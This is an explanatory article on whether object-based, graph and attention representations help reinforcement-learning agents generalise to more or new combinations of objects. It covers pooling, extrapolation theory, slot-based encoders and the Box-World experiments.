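# Do graph and object-based representations help reinforcement-learning agents generalise to new combinations of objects?

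## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment. Many agents receive a description of that environment as one long list of numbers or as an image. Some researchers instead divide the description into separate objects, often with the relations between them, hoping the agent will cope with combinations of objects that were not in its training.

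In *Policy Architectures for Compositional Generalization in Control*, Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to push three cubes to three marked places on a table. They then tested it with up to six cubes and no further training, which researchers call a zero-shot test. The physics of pushing a cube stays the same, but the input to the neural network that controls the arm changes, and how much it changes depends on how the scene is represented.

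The simplest representation is a flat list that gives the position of each cube, then the target for each cube. The designer feeds the whole list to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every unit of a layer takes input from all the outputs of the previous layer. An MLP used this way is a flat encoder. If each cube and each target has three coordinates, three cubes need eighteen numbers and six cubes need thirty-six, leaving aside the gripper. An MLP has separate weights for every place in the list, so a network built for eighteen numbers cannot accept thirty-six. The usual solution is padding, in which the designer adds three imaginary cubes and three imaginary targets during training, with all their coordinates set to zero, so that the list has thirty-six places from the start.

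Padding makes the larger scene fit, but the network learns nothing from it about a fourth cube. Training adjusts each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and the padded inputs are always zero. When a real fourth cube appears, its coordinates are multiplied by weights that training has never adjusted.

An image avoids the problem of input size because it has the same number of pixels whether it shows three cubes or six. But a holistic encoder compresses the image into one code with no part reserved for any particular cube, and a table with more cubes may produce codes unlike any in training.

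The alternative is to give the agent a set of entities. An entity is any item the input can be divided into, such as a cube, a robot joint or a cell of an image grid. For the arm, each entity is a vector holding one cube's state, its target and the state of the gripper. The same small network processes each vector, and the agent adds up the results before it chooses an action. Going from three cubes to six therefore means six passes instead of three, with the same weights. A graph adds relations to the set. Each cube becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes that affect each other, such as a cube and the cube it rests on. If nobody knows in advance which pairs matter, the designer can join all of them, which takes 6 one-way edges for three cubes and 30 for six.

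The agent works the same way whichever form it receives. At each step it is in some state and takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward. In the cube task, the reward can simply be 0 when every cube is close to its target and −1 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that much research in the field tests a policy in exactly the environment where it trained, which reveals little about how it would perform elsewhere.

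### Message passing and self-attention

A graph network computes by passing messages along edges. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with rubber balls joined by springs, where the task is to predict how the balls will move. Each node holds a ball's position, velocity and mass. Each edge holds a spring's stiffness, and a global vector holds properties of the whole system, such as gravity.

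1. **Edge update.** For every edge, a learned function takes the edge's own values, the values of the two nodes it joins and the global vector, and returns a message. For the springs, the message might be the force between two balls.
2. **Aggregation.** Every node combines the messages that arrive along its edges into one vector, usually by adding them. This gives the total force on each ball.
3. **Node update.** A second learned function takes that total, the node's old values and the global vector, and returns the node's new values, here the ball's new position and velocity.
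4. **Global output.** The network pools all edges and all nodes, and a third learned function turns the result into one vector for the whole graph, such as the total energy. In an agent, this vector can determine the next action.

In symbols, with $r_k$ and $s_k$ for the nodes at the receiving and sending ends of edge $k$, and bars for pooled quantities:

$$e'_k=\phi^e(e_k,v_{r_k},v_{s_k},u)\qquad \bar e'_i=\sum_{k:\,r_k=i}e'_k\qquad v'_i=\phi^v(\bar e'_i,v_i,u)\qquad u'=\phi^u(\bar e',\bar v',u)$$

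After one round a node has information from its direct neighbours, and after two rounds from their neighbours as well.

Two properties of this scheme matter for the cubes. First, the network applies one edge function to every edge and one node function to every node, so the same weights run on a graph of any size. Sharing weights also makes better use of data. Battaglia and colleagues point out that a single scene of four balls, each joined to all the others, supplies twelve examples of how a pair interacts. Second, the global output is permutation invariant. A sum is the same in any order, so the output does not depend on the order in which the designer lists the cubes. A flat encoder does not guarantee this. Three cubes allow 6 orderings and six cubes allow 720, and in the worst case an MLP has to learn each ordering as a separate problem. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best policy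 in tasks like this one ignores the order. How well the network handles larger scenes also depends on whether it pools by sum, mean or maximum.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, perform much the same operation under other names. Their central step is self-attention. Three learned matrices turn each entity's vector $h_i$ into a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies the query of entity $i$ with the key of every entity $j$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Entity $i$ then receives the weighted sum of all the values:

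$$w_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\,(W_Q h_i\cdot W_K h_j)\qquad m_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,W_V h_j$$

Joshi (2025) compares the two procedures in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*. The weighted value $w_{ij}W_V h_j$ is the message from $j$ to $i$, the sum is the aggregation, and the small MLP that follows in every transformer layer is the node update. Every entity in the graph connects to every other. Work on reinforcement learning uses the same description, for example *My Body is a Cage* (2020), a study of controllers for simulated bodies.

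With a sparse graph, the designer decides which entities may influence each other, whereas with attention the network computes the strength of every link for each input. The amount of computation attention needs grows with the square of the number of entities. Language models also tag each word with its position in the sentence. Zhou and colleagues leave these tags out because the order of the cubes has no meaning. A transformer that relates objects in this way is called an entity transformer.

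### Three kinds of test

Authors use "compositional" and "combinatorial" generalisation for several abilities, and a change that improves one can worsen another. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged one of their networks, it became better at combining skills and worse at handling five or six cubes.

A test of *recombination* presents familiar parts in new combinations. For example, an agent that has learned to push two cubes in some episodes and flip two switches in others must do both in the same episode. Properties can also be recombined, as when an agent trained with red cubes on the left and blue cubes on the right is tested with a blue cube on the left.

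*Count extrapolation* changes the number of entities, for example from three cubes to six. Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026) note in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* that, unlike most other shifts, this one changes the dimension of the state as well as the values in it. This is why padding is needed.

*Length extrapolation* tests an agent on tasks that need more steps in sequence than any training task did. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) built a grid puzzle called Box-World, in which each box holds the key to another box and the last one holds a gem. The training levels required opening at most four boxes in the right order, and the test levels required six, eight or ten.

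The number of objects and the length of the task often rise together. Six cubes need about twice as many pushes as three, and a longer chain in Box-World puts more boxes on the grid. An agent that fails such a test may have struggled with the extra objects or with the longer task, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. To separate them, a test can add objects that the agent can ignore, or keep the same few objects and require more moves.

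The names vary from paper to paper. Kirk and colleagues borrow two terms from research on language, *systematicity* for recombination and *productivity* for going beyond the lengths in the training data. In block stacking, they apply productivity to both the number of blocks and the complexity of the stack. *COGITAO* (2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles without reinforcement learning, tests these cases separately: one set of tests pairs known transformations in new ways, another chains three transformations after training on at most two, and a third shows three or four objects after training on one or two. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026) also separates new pairings of position and colour from changes in the number of entities. However, its only measure for new pairings is how quickly an agent learns, which is a weaker test than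 withholding some pairings from training.

### Where the idea came from

Around 2000, Sašo Džeroski, Luc De Raedt and Kurt Driessens combined reinforcement learning with logic programming to create relational reinforcement learning. Their agent described its world in logical statements about objects. In a world of stacked blocks, a statement such as "A is above B" can describe any two blocks, so a rule learned with one pair applies immediately to another. But the designer had to supply the vocabulary for these statements. In 2018, Zambaldi and colleagues applied the idea to deep learning by treating each cell of a processed image as an entity and using self-attention to learn the relations between entities.

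In the same year, Battaglia and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published the position paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary. They define combinatorial generalisation as "constructing new inferences, predictions, and behaviors from known building blocks". Their argument starts from inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learning method to prefer one solution over another when both fit the data. An image network is biased towards local patterns that may appear anywhere in the picture, and a recurrent network towards rules that stay the same over time. A fully connected layer has almost no such bias. Battaglia and colleagues proposed the graph network because no standard layer was suited to arbitrary relations among an arbitrary number of things. Its relational inductive bias comes from its edges, which specify which entities interact, and its shared functions, which make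 it treat similar pairs in the same way.

Some bias of this sort is unavoidable. In *Relational Structural Causal Models*, Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) prove that data from some combinations of objects do not determine what happens in an unseen combination without added assumptions. Their example is a car at a crossing. Under one rule, the car brakes if any of its signals shows "walk"; under another, it brakes if an odd number of them do. The rules agree as long as no car in the data obeys more than one signal. With two signals on "walk" and nobody crossing, the car brakes with probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. More one-signal data would not distinguish the rules, so the learner's built-in preferences determine which one it learns. A graph network has a structure that narrows the set of possible rules, but it can represent both of these and so still depends on such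 preferences to choose between them.

Battaglia and colleagues supported their case with studies in which graph networks handled larger or smaller problems than those in training, including physical systems with half or double the number of entities. Most of these studies concerned physical prediction, optimisation or logic, and only a few trained agents to act. They also wrote that a single graph network supports a form of combinatorial generalisation automatically, because it can operate on graphs of any size and shape. The network can accept such graphs as input, but only experiments can show whether it then acts well. Battaglia and colleagues conceded that no method of the time could reliably extract discrete entities from raw images.

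### What a fair comparison holds equal

Most of the experiments compare an agent with structure to an agent without it. The difference in their scores is meaningful only if several other things match.

Two representations may differ in the information they give the agent as well as in their form. If a designer draws an edge from each block to the block beneath it, the graph network receives facts about the task that a list of coordinates leaves implicit. Comparing exact positions from a simulator with camera images is even worse, because the quality of the input changes along with its form. Zhou and colleagues avoid both problems by giving their MLP and their entity-based networks the same numbers, arranged differently.

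The format of the actions can matter even more. An agent that chooses "put block 4 on block 2" has far less to learn than one that steers a gripper at every instant. Mattes and colleagues observe that scaling to more objects is easy when a planner with a known model searches for the order and predefined movements handle the objects, so they compare their method with policies that learn the motion itself. A graph network can also attach one action to every edge, so its list of choices grows with the number of objects, while an ordinary MLP has a fixed number of outputs.

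Network size and training effort need the same care. The first layer of a flat encoder grows with the number of entities it must accommodate, while the number of weights in a set or graph network stays the same. Size alone can change the results, as Zhou and colleagues showed with their enlarged network. An equal training budget means the same number of environment steps and the same tuning effort. Identical settings are not always fairest, since a learning rate that suits an MLP may be too high for a transformer.

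The last condition, and the one experiments most often fail to meet, is success on the training task. A common measure of generalisation is the generalisation gap, the difference between performance in training and in testing. Suppose one agent solves 98% of its training levels and 88% of the test levels, while another solves 2% and 0%. The second agent has a smaller gap, 2 points rather than 10, but it does not generalise better. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model at chance level in both training and testing has a gap of zero, and they recommend the gap only as a supplement to the test score.

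Test scores alone mislead in the opposite direction. The MLP of Zhou and colleagues never learned to arrange three cubes, so its failure with six is good evidence that the entity-based networks learn the task more easily, but no evidence about generalisation. Mattes and colleagues trained ten alternatives to their own method on the same robot, task, reward and numbers of cubes. Because nine of them broke down within the numbers they had trained on, Mattes and colleagues write that the comparison cannot show how those nine would extrapolate. A flat or holistic baseline becomes informative about generalisation once it has mastered the training task, even if that takes more data or a more gradual curriculum. Published scores cannot replace a controlled comparison, because they come from different tasks, simulators and robots. Mattes and colleagues reported in November 2026 that no controlled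 comparison of the published methods existed for scenes of more than about eight objects.

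## What theory predicts about structured networks

Proofs avoid the difficulties of making a fair experimental comparison, but they depend on assumptions. Theorists have studied what an agent gains by ignoring the order of the objects and what happens inside a network as the number of objects grows. They have also asked when a network that learns objects from images can represent combinations it has never seen.

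### Why the order of the objects does not matter

Researchers model the cycle of states, actions and rewards as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Zhou and colleagues define a special case, the entity-factored MDP, for tasks such as arranging cubes. The state $s=(u,e_1,\dots,e_N)$ consists of the agent's own state $u$, such as the position and velocity of the gripper, and one vector $e_i$ for each of $N$ entities. The goal $g=(g_1,\dots,g_N)$ gives every entity a target. Rewards and dynamics must have this form:

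$$\mathcal R(s,g)=\mathcal R\big(\{\tilde r(e_i,g_i,u)\}_{i=1}^N\big)\qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=P\big((u',\{e'_i\}_{i=1}^N)\mid(u,\{e_i\}_{i=1}^N),a\big)$$

The curly brackets denote sets, which have no order. The function $\tilde r$ scores one entity against its own target, and $\mathcal R$ combines the scores, for instance by requiring every cube to reach its target. Now let $\sigma$ be any reshuffling of the list that keeps each cube paired with its target. The definition implies

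$$\mathcal R(\sigma s,\sigma g)=\mathcal R(s,g)\qquad P(\sigma s'\mid\sigma s,a)=P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The entities may still differ, and they may affect one another. In some of the tasks, cubes and switches appear together, and a bit in each vector marks which is which. The symmetry breaks when the vectors omit a difference that matters. For example, if one cube is heavier than another and the state doesn't include weight, swapping the two in the list changes what happens when the robot pushes them.

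The proof that an optimal agent can ignore the order uses the action-value function $Q^*(s,a,g)$. This is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. A standard procedure, value iteration, computes it by starting from $Q_0=0$ and repeating the update

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a,g)=\mathcal R(s,g)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a',g)$$

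1. $Q_0$ is zero everywhere, so reshuffling the entities cannot change it.
2. Suppose that reshuffling does not change $Q_k$ either, and apply the update to the reshuffled state $\sigma s$ and goal $\sigma g$. The reward term equals $\mathcal R(s,g)$ by the first symmetry.
3. By the second symmetry, $P(s'\mid\sigma s,a)=P(\sigma^{-1}s'\mid s,a)$, where $\sigma^{-1}$ undoes the reshuffling. By the assumption about $Q_k$, its value at $s'$ and $\sigma g$ equals its value at $\sigma^{-1}s'$ and $g$.
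4. The sum now contains $\sigma^{-1}s'$ wherever the original contained $s'$. As $s'$ runs through all states, so does $\sigma^{-1}s'$, and the two sums are equal. Reshuffling therefore leaves $Q_{k+1}$ unchanged.
5. The sequence converges to $Q^*$, which inherits the property. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest $Q^*$, and this action is the same for every ordering.

The last step assumes that one action is strictly best. If two actions tie, a policy could use the order of the list to choose between them and still be optimal, but a policy that ignores the order would do equally well. Zhou and colleagues also assume discrete states for simplicity, although a robot's positions are continuous. The action must also not refer to a place in the list. Moving a gripper two centimetres to the left meets this condition, but "pick up cube 4" does not, because the same cube may be number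 2 after a reshuffle. For actions like this, the network's output must reshuffle along with its input, a property called equivariance.

A rough count shows how much the symmetry could reduce the number of cases. Suppose each cube and its target can be in 100 situations. Three cubes then produce 1,000,000 ordered lists but only 171,700 unordered ones, a reduction by a factor of about 5.8. Six cubes produce a trillion ordered lists and about 1.6 billion unordered ones, a factor of about 620. These factors are below the number of possible orderings, 6 for three cubes and 720 for six, because some lists contain the same situation more than once.

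An MLP does not memorise a table of lists, so it may lose much less than these factors suggest. In *Graph Neural Networks for Wireless Communications*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compare graph networks with MLPs on optimisation problems such as setting the power of many radio transmitters. They prove that, for a graph of $n$ nodes, a graph network has a generalisation error $O(n)$ times lower than an MLP and needs $O(n^2)$ times fewer training examples. The saving in examples grows with the square of the number of nodes, far more slowly than the number of orderings. This kind of analysis normally assumes that test and training problems come from the same distribution, so it explains faster learning but does not cover problems larger than those in training.

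### Deep Sets and the effect of pooling

Zaheer and colleagues proposed Deep Sets, one of the simplest networks with this symmetry, in 2017:

$$\mathrm{DS}(\{x_1,\dots,x_N\})=\rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(x_i)\Big)$$

In the cube task, $\phi$ is the small network applied to each cube's vector, and $\rho$ maps the sum of the outputs to an action. Both are usually MLPs. Zaheer and colleagues also showed that such a network can approximate essentially any permutation-invariant function if $\phi$ and $\rho$ are expressive enough. In practice, though, $\phi$ receives only one cube at a time, so $\rho$ must compute from the sum whether one cube blocks another. An entity transformer instead combines information from different cubes before pooling.

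A network that sums over cubes can take any number of them, but the symmetry only relates different orderings of the same cubes. The proof doesn't connect the best action for three cubes with the best action for six, so a network can be correct on every set of three and still be wrong on every set of six.

The network's output for a larger set depends heavily on how it pools the entities. For example, an agent that must brake when any obstacle is near might be trained with 3 entities and tested with 30, with only one entity near in each case.

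| Pooling method | What the entities contribute | 3 entities | 30 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 each | 3 | 30 |
| Mean | 1 from the near obstacle, 0 from the rest | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Maximum | 1 from the near obstacle, 0 from the rest | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax weight on the near obstacle | score of 2 for the near obstacle, 0 for the rest | 0.79 | 0.20 |

The sum grows tenfold, so $\rho$ receives totals far larger than any in training. The obstacle contributes less to the mean, so if $\rho$ has learned to brake when the mean is above 0.2, it brakes in training but not in the test. The maximum stays the same, as does a minimum if each entity contributes its distance and the added ones are farther away. The softmax weight on the relevant object falls from $e^2/(e^2+2) \approx 0.79$ with 3 entities to $e^2/(e^2+29) \approx 0.20$ with 30, so most of the attention goes to irrelevant objects.

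A sum would also stay at 1 if the distant entities contributed exactly zero, but a learned $\phi$ rarely outputs exact zeros. If each distant entity contributes 0.05, the total rises from 1.10 to 2.45.

No pooling method is best for every task. An agent that must not overload a lorry needs the total weight of the boxes, which a sum can represent but a maximum cannot. Even in the obstacle example, adding entities leaves the maximum unchanged only if none of them produces a higher value than the relevant obstacle.

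### Outside the range of the training data

The sum of 30 in the table would not be a problem if $\rho$ gave sensible outputs for inputs unlike its training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how MLPs behave on such inputs. They considered the common type built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Away from the training data, the predictions of such a network quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. Xu and colleagues proved this for an idealised two-layer network with infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training range.

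An MLP that has learned a quadratic curve therefore follows it only inside the training range. It can extrapolate a linear function correctly, but only if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to negative values, or held one input constant, errors outside the training range became much larger.

Graph networks consist of MLPs joined by pooling steps, and some work on larger graphs than they were trained on. Xu and colleagues explain this with their linear algorithmic alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network should extrapolate if its architecture already performs the nonlinear steps of the algorithm that solves the task, because its MLPs then have only linear steps to learn.

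Their main example is finding the shortest path in a graph. The Bellman–Ford algorithm keeps an estimate $d[u]$ of the distance to each node $u$ and repeatedly updates it from the neighbours $v$ and the lengths $w(v,u)$ of the connecting edges:

$$d_k[u]=\min_{v}\big(d_{k-1}[v]+w(v,u)\big)$$

A graph network that takes the minimum over incoming messages has the same form, so its MLP only needs to learn addition, which is linear. If the network sums its messages instead, its MLPs must reproduce the minimum, which they can learn to do only within the training range. In the experiments, networks with minimum pooling extrapolated well and networks with sum pooling did not.

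Xu and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for an even simpler task, finding the largest number of neighbours any node has. Suppose all nodes have the same features, so every edge carries the same message $c$. After one round, a node with $m$ neighbours holds $m\cdot c$. Summing over nodes then gives $2c$ times the number of edges, which does not determine the answer. For example, a four-node star and a four-node chain both have three edges, but the largest number of neighbours is three in the star and two in the chain. Taking the maximum over nodes instead gives the right number multiplied by $c$, if $c$ is positive, and the last MLP only has to rescale it. The guarantee still requires the training graphs to vary, and it does not hold if every one is a ring, where all nodes have two neighbours.

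The input can also supply the nonlinear step. To predict how bodies move under gravity, a network normally has to learn that the pull falls with the square of the distance. Xu and colleagues computed the term $m_v(x_v-x_u)/\lVert x_u-x_v\rVert^3$ for each pair of bodies and attached it to the edge between them. The network already had the masses and positions, so the term added no new information, but it improved predictions for unseen masses and distances.

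These findings may explain why Zhou and colleagues' enlarged Deep Sets policy did better than their standard one with three cubes but worse with five or six. The standard policy uses a single linear layer for $\rho$, while the enlarged one uses a two-layer MLP. The extra layer can fit a curve to the totals that three cubes produce, and that curve may be wrong for the totals of six. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

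For most control tasks the hypothesis gives little practical guidance, because nobody has a formula for pushing cubes around a table comparable to the known algorithm for shortest paths. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right nonlinear step often takes expert knowledge or an extensive search.

### Larger graphs and more entities

Nodes in a larger graph may also have new kinds of neighbourhood. In *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020) describe neighbourhoods using $d$-patterns. If all nodes have the same features, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbours, and its 2-pattern adds how many neighbours each of those has. A network with $d$ rounds of message passing gives the same output for any two nodes with the same $d$-pattern.

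Yehudai and colleagues consider a task that such a network can solve, and assume that every large graph contains at least one node whose pattern never occurs in the small ones. They prove that a network at most three layers deeper can then be perfect on the small graphs and have an arbitrarily large error on all the large ones. For example, a correct network can count edges by adding up the number of neighbours of every node and halving the total. A faulty network might do the same for nodes with up to ten neighbours but give arbitrary values for nodes with more. If no training node has more than ten neighbours, both networks fit the training data equally well, just as both braking rules fit the one-signal data in Ejaz and Bareinboim's example.

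The theorem shows that a faulty solution exists, but not whether training would find it. To test this, Yehudai and colleagues labelled random graphs with the outputs of a fixed network and trained another network of the same design to reproduce them, so there was a solution that works for every size. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, with a 30% chance of an edge between each pair, which gives about 12 to 15 neighbours per node. At the same 30% chance, a graph of 150 nodes has about 45 neighbours per node, and the error grew with graph size. When the researchers lowered the chance to keep the number of neighbours the same, the network handled larger graphs much better. Deeper networks had more trouble, as the theory implies, because they distinguish more patterns.

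This makes the choice of edges important for an agent. In a fully connected graph, each block has two neighbours when there are three blocks and five when there are six, so adding blocks changes the pattern of every node. If edges join only blocks that touch, a longer row still consists mostly of blocks with two neighbours. The proof covers networks that sum their messages and nodes with a finite set of possible features, so it does not directly apply to robots with continuous positions.

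An entity transformer avoids one part of the problem, because its attention weights always add up to one and extra neighbours do not inflate the total. The cost is the dilution in the last row of the table. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that it is unavoidable. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest score that the network can assign. With the usual form of softmax, the weight $\alpha$ on any one of $n$ entities satisfies

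$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta}\le\alpha\le\frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

If $\delta$ is fixed, every weight shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Veličković and colleagues show that $\delta$ is bounded in any transformer whose inputs come from a finite vocabulary. Their proof relies on the inputs lying in a bounded region, as cubes on a table also do. The result matters for what they call sharp functions, whose output depends on a constant number of inputs however many there are. Finding the nearest cube is a sharp function, but taking an average is not.

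A network with a single attention step was trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 97.1% with 32, 81.3% with 256 and 12.4% with 16,384. Sharpening the softmax whenever its weights were too evenly spread raised accuracy at 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%.

How soon this matters depends on $\delta$. The score of 2 in the table is low compared with the average $\delta$ of about 5.7 that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B, a small open language model. An entity that scores 5.7 above all the others receives a weight of 0.91 among 30 entities and 0.50 among 300. Dilution alone should therefore do little harm when a task goes from three cubes to six, but it could do serious harm in a scene with hundreds of entities.

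### When learned objects recombine

So far we have assumed that each entity is already given as a vector. An agent with a camera first has to find the objects, and researchers often train an autoencoder to do this. An encoder turns the image into a few vectors called slots, ideally one per object, and a decoder redraws the image from the slots. Training adjusts both so that the redrawn image matches the original. A test of recombination checks whether the model still assigns one slot to each object when the combination is new.

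Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, give conditions under which the decoder succeeds. Their decoder is additive, which means that it draws a separate picture from each slot $z_k$ and adds them:

$$\hat f(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat f_k(z_k)$$

Lachapelle and colleagues tested an additive decoder on images of two balls that moved up and down. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half, but each ball appeared at every height while the other was low. An additive decoder can learn the picture of each ball at each height and add two of them to draw a scene that was not in its training data. In the experiment it did so, and an ordinary decoder did not, although both reconstructed the training images almost perfectly. The additive model's learned vectors also tracked the height of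 each ball in the unseen scenes better, scoring 89.5 out of 100 against 73.7 for the ordinary model.

The guarantee requires that the true images themselves be sums of one picture per object, that the model reconstruct the training images exactly, and that the pictures change in a sufficiently nonlinear way as the objects move. The training set must also be connected, meaning that a series of small changes leads from any scene in it to any other. Otherwise the slots for the two balls may swap roles between separate regions of the data.

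An agent, however, uses the encoder. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, show that a decoder can draw new combinations correctly while the encoder misreads them. They add a training step to close the gap. The model takes slots from two training images, mixes them into a new set $z'$, draws the corresponding image and encodes it again. The training penalises any difference between the slots that went in and those that come out:

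$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}=\mathbb E_{z'}\,\big\lVert \hat g(\hat f(z'))-z'\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat g$ is the encoder. The resulting theorem guarantees recombination under three main requirements. Every possible state of every object must appear somewhere in the training images. The decoder must be additive, with each pixel depending on at most one object at a time. The model must reduce both the reconstruction error and the new penalty to zero.

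Wiedemer and colleagues then tested Slot Attention, a widely used object-centric model, on images of two simple shapes. They measured how accurately the slots predicted the shapes' true properties, where 1 is a perfect score. The standard model scored 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.81 on new ones. An additive decoder alone raised the score on new combinations to 0.83. Adding the extra step of training the encoder on recombined scenes raised it to 0.92, which was most of the improvement, and starting the slots from fixed instead of random values raised it to 0.94.

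Later work has relaxed the requirement that objects never interact in the image. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, build on a theorem that allows slots to affect the same pixels through polynomial terms of limited degree. They also explain why it is easier to impose structure on the decoder than on the encoder. In the simplest case, the decoder's mixed second derivatives between different slots must be zero, and a designer can build this in or penalise violations. The matching requirement on an encoder depends on the shape of the set of realistic images, and that shape is unknown for combinations missing from the training data.

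Brady and colleagues therefore use the decoder in two ways. One method searches at test time for the slots that make the decoder reproduce a new image. The other uses the decoder to generate new combinations on which to train the encoder further. On photorealistic synthetic images, both methods improved generalisation to new combinations without extra data. Encoders trained without a decoder often failed unless they were pretrained at large scale.

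*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a test where models answered questions about images with unseen combinations of object properties. Object-centric encoders did better on the harder combinations and with fewer training images. Holistic encoders caught up or overtook them only when the training data was large and diverse enough. The models only answered questions, so the result covers perception but not the choice of actions.

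Real tasks break many of the conditions in these theorems. Objects hide one another, and a robot's arm regularly passes in front of the things it handles. An additive decoder cannot render this, because it adds the images of the two objects where the nearer one should replace the other. Lachapelle and colleagues, and Wiedemer and colleagues in their experiments, left images with overlapping objects out of their data. Most object-centric models use decoders that handle overlap by making the slots compete for each pixel, which makes the decoders non-additive. The polynomial extension does not clearly solve the problem either, since a polynomial changes smoothly, while a cube that moves in front of another hides it abruptly.

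Identical objects cause a different difficulty because swapping two red cubes leaves the image unchanged, so no encoder can tell which cube belongs to which slot. Lachapelle and colleagues exclude this case. They also assume a fixed number of objects, so their theorem covers new pairings but not scenes with four cubes after training on three.

The requirement that every state of every object appear in the training data is especially hard to meet in reinforcement learning, because the agent's behaviour determines what it sees. An agent that has not learned to stack cubes collects no images of one cube on top of another. A designer who can place objects at random at the start of an episode can fill some of these gaps.

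The theorems concern how a model represents an image. They don't establish which action is right for a new combination of objects, so an agent with perfect slots would still have to work that out. For example, two cubes that each slide freely alone may jam when the gripper pushes one against the other, and an agent that has only seen them apart has no data on that.

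## Experiments in Box-World and StarCraft II

The theorems do not establish what a network learns in training, so the field relies on experiments for that. Zambaldi and colleagues ran some of the earliest in 2018. They compared an agent that relates entities through self-attention with one that does not, first on the key-and-box puzzle Box-World and then on small tasks from the video game StarCraft II.

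### The puzzle and the two agents

A Box-World level is a room of 12 by 12 pixels. The agent is a dark grey pixel. A loose key is a single coloured pixel, which the agent picks up by walking over it. A box is two pixels side by side. The right pixel is the lock, and its colour shows which key opens it. The left pixel is the content, which is usually another key but in one box is the gem, a white pixel. Each key works only once.

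Suppose the agent holds a red key and the room has two boxes with red locks. One contains a blue key, which opens the box with the gem. The other contains a green key, which opens nothing. If the agent opens the second box, it uses up the red key and can no longer reach the gem. Such a dead end is called a distractor branch and can be several boxes long. Every level has only one correct sequence of boxes. The agent earns 10 points for the gem and 1 for each correct box, and loses 1 for opening a distractor box, which also ends the level. Positions and colours change from level to level, so memorising a route doesn't help. An agent that moves at random solves 2.3% of the levels with one box and almost none with four.

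The relational agent passes the image through two small convolutional layers, which compute features for each cell of a grid from a small patch of pixels. It appends each cell's row and column to these features and treats the cells as entities in several blocks of self-attention. It then takes the maximum of each feature over all cells, and a small MLP turns the result into a move.

The control agent is the same except that three to six residual blocks replace the attention. Each block applies two convolutional layers and adds the result to its input. Each layer passes information only between neighbouring cells, so three blocks carry it six cells and six blocks carry it twelve. A key and its lock can be eleven cells apart, and attention connects them in a single step.

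Both agents therefore start from the same grid, and the experiment varies how information travels across it, so it does not compare a scene divided into objects with an undivided one. Most of the entities are patches of empty floor, and a box covers two cells. Cells are a better substitute for objects in Box-World than they would be in a photograph, though, because every key and lock is exactly one pixel.

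### Results in Box-World

Zambaldi and colleagues trained both agents on levels with one to four boxes and up to four distractor branches, then tested them on the longer sequences without further training. In a separate test, the correct path required key-lock combinations that had appeared only on distractor branches during training.

| Levels | Relational agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels, 1 to 4 boxes | over 98% | under 75% |
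| 6 boxes | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| Key–lock combinations new to the correct path | 97% | 13% |

The attention weights suggest how the relational agent solved the puzzle. In one part of the network, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. A key and its lock have the same colour, which makes them easy to match, so the researchers repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes instead of colours and found the same links. One attention block was enough when distractor branches were one box long, but branches of three boxes required more. This fits message passing, in which each round can follow a chain one link further.

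The control agent's poor result on longer levels is harder to interpret because it had not mastered the training levels. If the four training lengths were equally common, an agent that solved every level with up to three boxes and none with four would score 75%, and its failure with six boxes would continue its failure with four. A constant chance of a mistake at each box does not explain the result, because an agent that solved 75% of four-box levels that way would still solve about 65% of six-box levels, and the control solved 5%. The control had probably learned something that worked only for short sequences, but the experiment cannot show whether a control that solved 98% of the training levels would have done as badly.

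The relational agent may also have solved levels with ten boxes without planning further ahead than it did in training. To choose between two boxes, an agent can follow each branch just far enough to find out which one is a dead end, without tracing the whole path to the gem. If the distractor branches are no longer than in training, this check takes the same number of steps whether the correct path has four boxes or ten. Zambaldi and colleagues did not establish whether their agent worked this way. If it did, the test measured whether the agent could apply a familiar check more often, in a more crowded room.

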